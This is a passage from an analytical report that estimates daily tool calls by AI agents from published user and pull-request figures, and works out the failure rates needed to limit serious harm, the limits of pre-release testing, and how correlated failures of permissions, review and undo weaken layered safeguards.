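| A misread or forgotten instruction | Session | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Instructions planted by an attacker | Untrusted input read | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| A flaw shared by every copy | Model version | 1 | 1 in 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The expected total is 1,700 wrong emails, but a test that gave the agent one email at a time would mostly reveal slips and give an estimate of about 100. More than half of the expected total comes from a flaw that has a 5% chance of appearing. In most years, the company would therefore see about 700 wrong emails or fewer, and might conclude that its forecast was too pessimistic.

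The four rows also need different tests. A developer can study slips by sampling single actions, but finding misread instructions requires complete sessions. Finding weaknesses to planted text requires determined human attackers. For shared flaws, there are too few model versions to give a reliable rate, so limiting the damage is more practical than measuring the risk. If the company gave each new version 1% of the emails at first, and found the flaw before going further, the flaw would cause 200 wrong emails instead of 20,000.

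## What do the public figures add up to, and how low must the failure rate be?

Agents probably make around half a billion tool calls a day, although the public figures are compatible with a range from about 100 million to 8 billion. Limiting serious harm to one call a year would require a failure rate of about five in a trillion. No test could demonstrate a rate that low. Reviews, permissions and undo functions can make up much of the difference between the rate tests can demonstrate and the rate required, provided they don't all fail at once.

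### How many people use agents?

OpenAI publishes the most recent user counts. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026. By June 2 it had over 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and began counting its users together with those of Codex.

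| Date in 2026 | Products | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Codex | 1.6 million |
| June 2 | Codex | Over 5 million |
| July 21 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 10 million |
| September 29 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |
| Mid-October | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 40 million |

The July figure is from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports the September figure, which OpenAI announced at its developer day. The latest figure is from 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by the technology outlet Every.

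The eightfold rise since June compares different user populations, because in July Codex's desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, which put an agent in front of many people who had never looked for one. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not explained what a person must do to count as active, or said how many of the new users were ChatGPT users who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. The mid-July milestones of six to nine million also covered both products, so the number of people using Codex alone is unknown.

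Anthropic doesn't publish a user count for Claude Code. Willison (2026) quotes its February statement that weekly users had doubled since January 1, without a starting number. The only indication of the number is second-hand and comes from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), which puts Codex at about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year and under a million in the first quarter, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number. The first-quarter figure can't hold for March, when Codex had 1.6 million. If it holds for January and February, Claude Code had at least 2.4 to 4 million weekly users in those months. The estimate below assumes that Claude Code had grown to 10 million weekly users by the autumn, and that all other agent products together had another 10 million.

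### Two routes to a total

The first estimate starts from GitHub's 110 million pull requests in September, or about 3.7 million a day. Nobody has published the average number of tool calls behind each pull request. The low value in the table is based on one average Copilot session per pull request, which is 44 tool calls. The middle value is based on one average session in the logs from Zhu and colleagues, which is about 100, and the high value on three such sessions.

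The second route starts from people:

tool calls per day = weekly users × requests per user per week × tool calls per request ÷ 7

Requests per user are the weakest input. The average coding session in the logs from Zhu and colleagues has about nine requests, so ten requests a week is roughly one session, and 50 is roughly one every working day. Three a week would fit someone who only tries an agent now and then. Coding agents average eight to eleven tool calls per request. The low value of four calls allows for simpler requests from people who don't write software.

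| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route one:** agent pull requests per day | 3.7 million | 3.7 million | 3.7 million | Measured by GitHub |
| Tool calls per pull request | 44 | 100 | 300 | Inferred from session lengths; the high value is assumed |
| Tool calls per day | 160 million | 370 million | 1.1 billion | Calculated |
| **Route two:** weekly users | 40 million | 60 million | 100 million | 40 million measured by OpenAI, the rest assumed |
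| Requests per user per week | 3 | 10 | 50 | Assumed |
| Tool calls per request | 4 | 8 | 11 | Measured for coding; the low value is assumed |
| Tool calls per day | 69 million | 690 million | 7.9 billion | Calculated |

All of the spread in route one comes from the number of tool calls per pull request. In route two, the high result is about 115 times the low one. Requests per user account for a factor of 17, more than the other two inputs combined. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of turns its agents complete in a week.

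The middle values differ by less than a factor of two, but this agreement is weak evidence for either estimate. Both rely on the same few sets of coding logs, and assuming 30 requests a week instead of ten would have given 2 billion.

The lowest result, 69 million tool calls a day, is too low, because the June sample of Copilot logs alone contained 111 million a day. Commit counts suggest the total could be well above the middle values. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September, or about 246 million a day. If a pull request takes 100 tool calls and has 2.6 commits, as in *AIDev*, each commit represents about 38 tool calls. Agents would then make about 470 million calls a day if they wrote 5% of commits, the share that carried an AI tool's signature in March, and 3.7 billion if they wrote 40%, their share of pull requests.

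Half a billion calls a day is therefore a reasonable central estimate, and more likely too low than too high. If a third of those calls change something, agents take about 170 million actions a day. If 0.8% of all calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, agents make 4 million irreversible calls a day.

### What neither route covers

Many companies build their own agents on a model provider's programming interface, for example to answer customers. OpenAI's count doesn't include the users of these agents, and most of them don't open pull requests. Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to count because no provider sees their calls.

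Background jobs are partly missing too. Route one includes them only when they end in a pull request, and route two starts from requests that people make, so it misses jobs that start without one. On Ant Group's platform, over a third of tasks started without a new request from a person. Johnston and colleagues at OpenAI also left runs started by batch scripts out of their figures for agent running time.

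Ordinary chatbots also call tools. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in one week of June used at least one tool. By late September, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家. If each user sent ten messages a week and the June share still held, ChatGPT would make at least 375 million tool calls a day, about as many as the middle estimate from route one. Most are probably web searches and other read-only calls, so they matter more for risks such as planted instructions than for unwanted changes.

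### From exposure to a required rate

Rearranging the basic formula for expected failures gives the highest failure rate that a given exposure allows:

required failure rate = failures tolerated per year ÷ exposure per year

Atlassian's server has a measured exposure of five million tool calls per working day, or 1.25 billion a year at 250 working days. Keeping serious failures to one a year would require a failure rate of no more than 0.8 per billion calls. If only writes can cause a serious failure, the exposure falls to about 417 million writes a year, and the limit rises to about 2.4 failures per billion writes.

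The table repeats this for all agents, with the range from 100 million to 8 billion calls a day in brackets. It applies Anthropic's irreversible share to Atlassian as well, although many changes to a work item are easy to reverse.

| Exposure | Units per year | Failures allowed per billion units |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, all calls | 1.25 billion | 0.8 |
| Atlassian, writes | 417 million | 2.4 |
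| Atlassian, irreversible calls at 0.8% | 10 million | 100 |
| All agents, all calls | 183 billion (37 billion to 2.9 trillion) | 0.005 (0.0003 to 0.03) |
| All agents, irreversible calls at 0.8% | 1.5 billion (290 million to 23 billion) | 0.7 (0.04 to 3.4) |

Counting only irreversible calls loosens the requirement 125-fold. The number of failures someone would accept matters as much as the choice of unit. One failure a year across every agent in the world is a strict standard, and someone who would accept 1,000 can multiply the last column by 1,000. An average of one failure a year still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given year, so a company that wanted a 95% chance of a year without any would need a rate twenty times lower.

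Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. If agents' irreversible calls failed at that rate, there would still be about 1,900 failures a year, or five a day. Many would be trivial, such as a meeting reminder sent to the wrong colleague.

The requirement also gets stricter as use grows. OpenAI's combined user count quadrupled between late July and mid-October. If tool calls had grown as fast, its agents' failure rate per call would have had to fall by three quarters in under three months to keep the number of failures constant. New users probably use the agents less, so calls may have grown more slowly than users.

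### The answer from counting conversations

At about 100 tool calls per session, half a billion calls a day is 5 million sessions a day, or 1.8 billion a year. A limit of one failure a year is then about 0.5 failures per billion sessions. This is the same limit as 0.005 failures per billion calls, though it looks easier to meet because the figure is a hundred times higher.

A target of "one failure in a million" would mean about 1,800 failures a year if it applied to sessions and 183,000 if it applied to tool calls. A developer used to counting chatbot conversations could set a familiar-sounding target and be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

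Counting people makes agents look small for a similar reason. The 40 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work are about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. Among people on personal plans in June, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens from the two products. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread.

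### What testing can show

By the rule of three, a developer needs three years' worth of exposure without a failure to show that an agent causes less than one failure per year of exposure, whatever the product. For Atlassian's server, that is 3.75 billion calls.

A large test before release might cover a million calls. If none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would allow up to 3,750 failures a year on Atlassian's server. The test would rule out a very bad agent but provide almost no evidence about whether the agent met the target.

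If calls are clustered in sessions of 100, with a correlation of 0.05 between calls in the same session, the design effect is about six and the three years become 18. No developer keeps the same model in service for nearly that long.

### Do safeguards make these rates meaningless?

A natural objection is that the model's own error rate doesn't need to be as low as one in a billion calls, because a wrong instruction causes harm only if permissions allow it, any reviewer misses it, and nobody undoes it in time. Other industries don't expect perfection from single components either.

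The objection is right about the model, but the required rate survives it. The 2.4 in a billion is a limit on writes that end in serious harm, after every safeguard has had its chance. It applies to the model and its safeguards together. To find out what it demands of the model alone, an analyst has to put the safeguards into the formula:

harmful failures = actions × mistakes per action × share that permissions let through × share that reviewers miss × share that nobody undoes in time

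Suppose each of the three safeguards on Atlassian's writes independently misses one serious mistake in ten. One mistake in 1,000 then causes harm, so the agent could make one serious mistake in 417,000 writes, rather than one in 417 million, and still meet the requirement. A developer could check the higher rate with about 1.25 million writes in a test environment, which would be expensive but feasible, while the lower rate is impractical to test.

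But the multiplication is only valid if each share is measured on the mistakes that got past the previous safeguard, which are not typical mistakes. Atlassian says its server respects existing permissions and lets administrators control which AI products connect. That stops an agent from editing a project its user has no access to, but not from making a wrong edit to the user's own project. A reviewer also expects to see edits of that kind, and if the reviewer misses the mistake, nobody may look again until it is too late to undo. The server's audit records help only once someone has a reason to search them.

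Safeguards can also fail together from a single cause. A user who switches on automatic approval removes the review from every action at once. An agent with an administrator's password may be able to delete both a database and its backups, which defeats permissions and undo in one go. If *c* is the chance that one cause disables everything, and the safeguards otherwise miss shares *a*, *b* and *d* independently, then:

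share of mistakes that cause harm = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b* × *d*

The shares in this table are invented, but the number of writes is Atlassian's.

| Safeguards on 417 million writes a year | Mistakes that cause harm | Serious mistakes allowed | Test writes needed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 417 million | 1.25 billion |
| Three independent ones, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 417,000 | 1.25 million |
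| The same, with a 1% chance that all fail together | 1.1% | 1 in 4.6 million | 14 million |
| Each miss makes the next likelier (10%, 50%, 80%) | 4% | 1 in 17 million | 50 million |

A 1% chance that the safeguards all fail together makes harm eleven times as common. A fourth, otherwise independent safeguard that missed 10% of mistakes would normally cut harm by 90%, but here it would cut it by only 8%. Finding the shared cause, such as the administrator's password, would reduce harm far more.

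A company can measure the joint failure rate, at least in part, by planting mistakes in its agents' work and counting how many get past every safeguard. To support a figure of 0.1%, it would need to plant about 3,000 mistakes and have none get through. Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer planted mistakes, because each has to meet only a 10% limit, but it can't show whether the safeguards miss the same mistakes.

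The formula also assumes that every action has safeguards. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and the other 20% had none that Claude could see. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, and the protected calls had three independent safeguards that each missed 10% of mistakes, about 20% of all mistakes would cause harm. Extending the same safeguards to half of the unprotected calls would then cut total harm by about half, while making the existing safeguards perfect would cut it by 0.4%. This may overstate the benefit of extending safeguards, because some of the unprotected calls may have had safeguards that didn't appear in the logs, and developers may leave low-risk calls unguarded on purpose.
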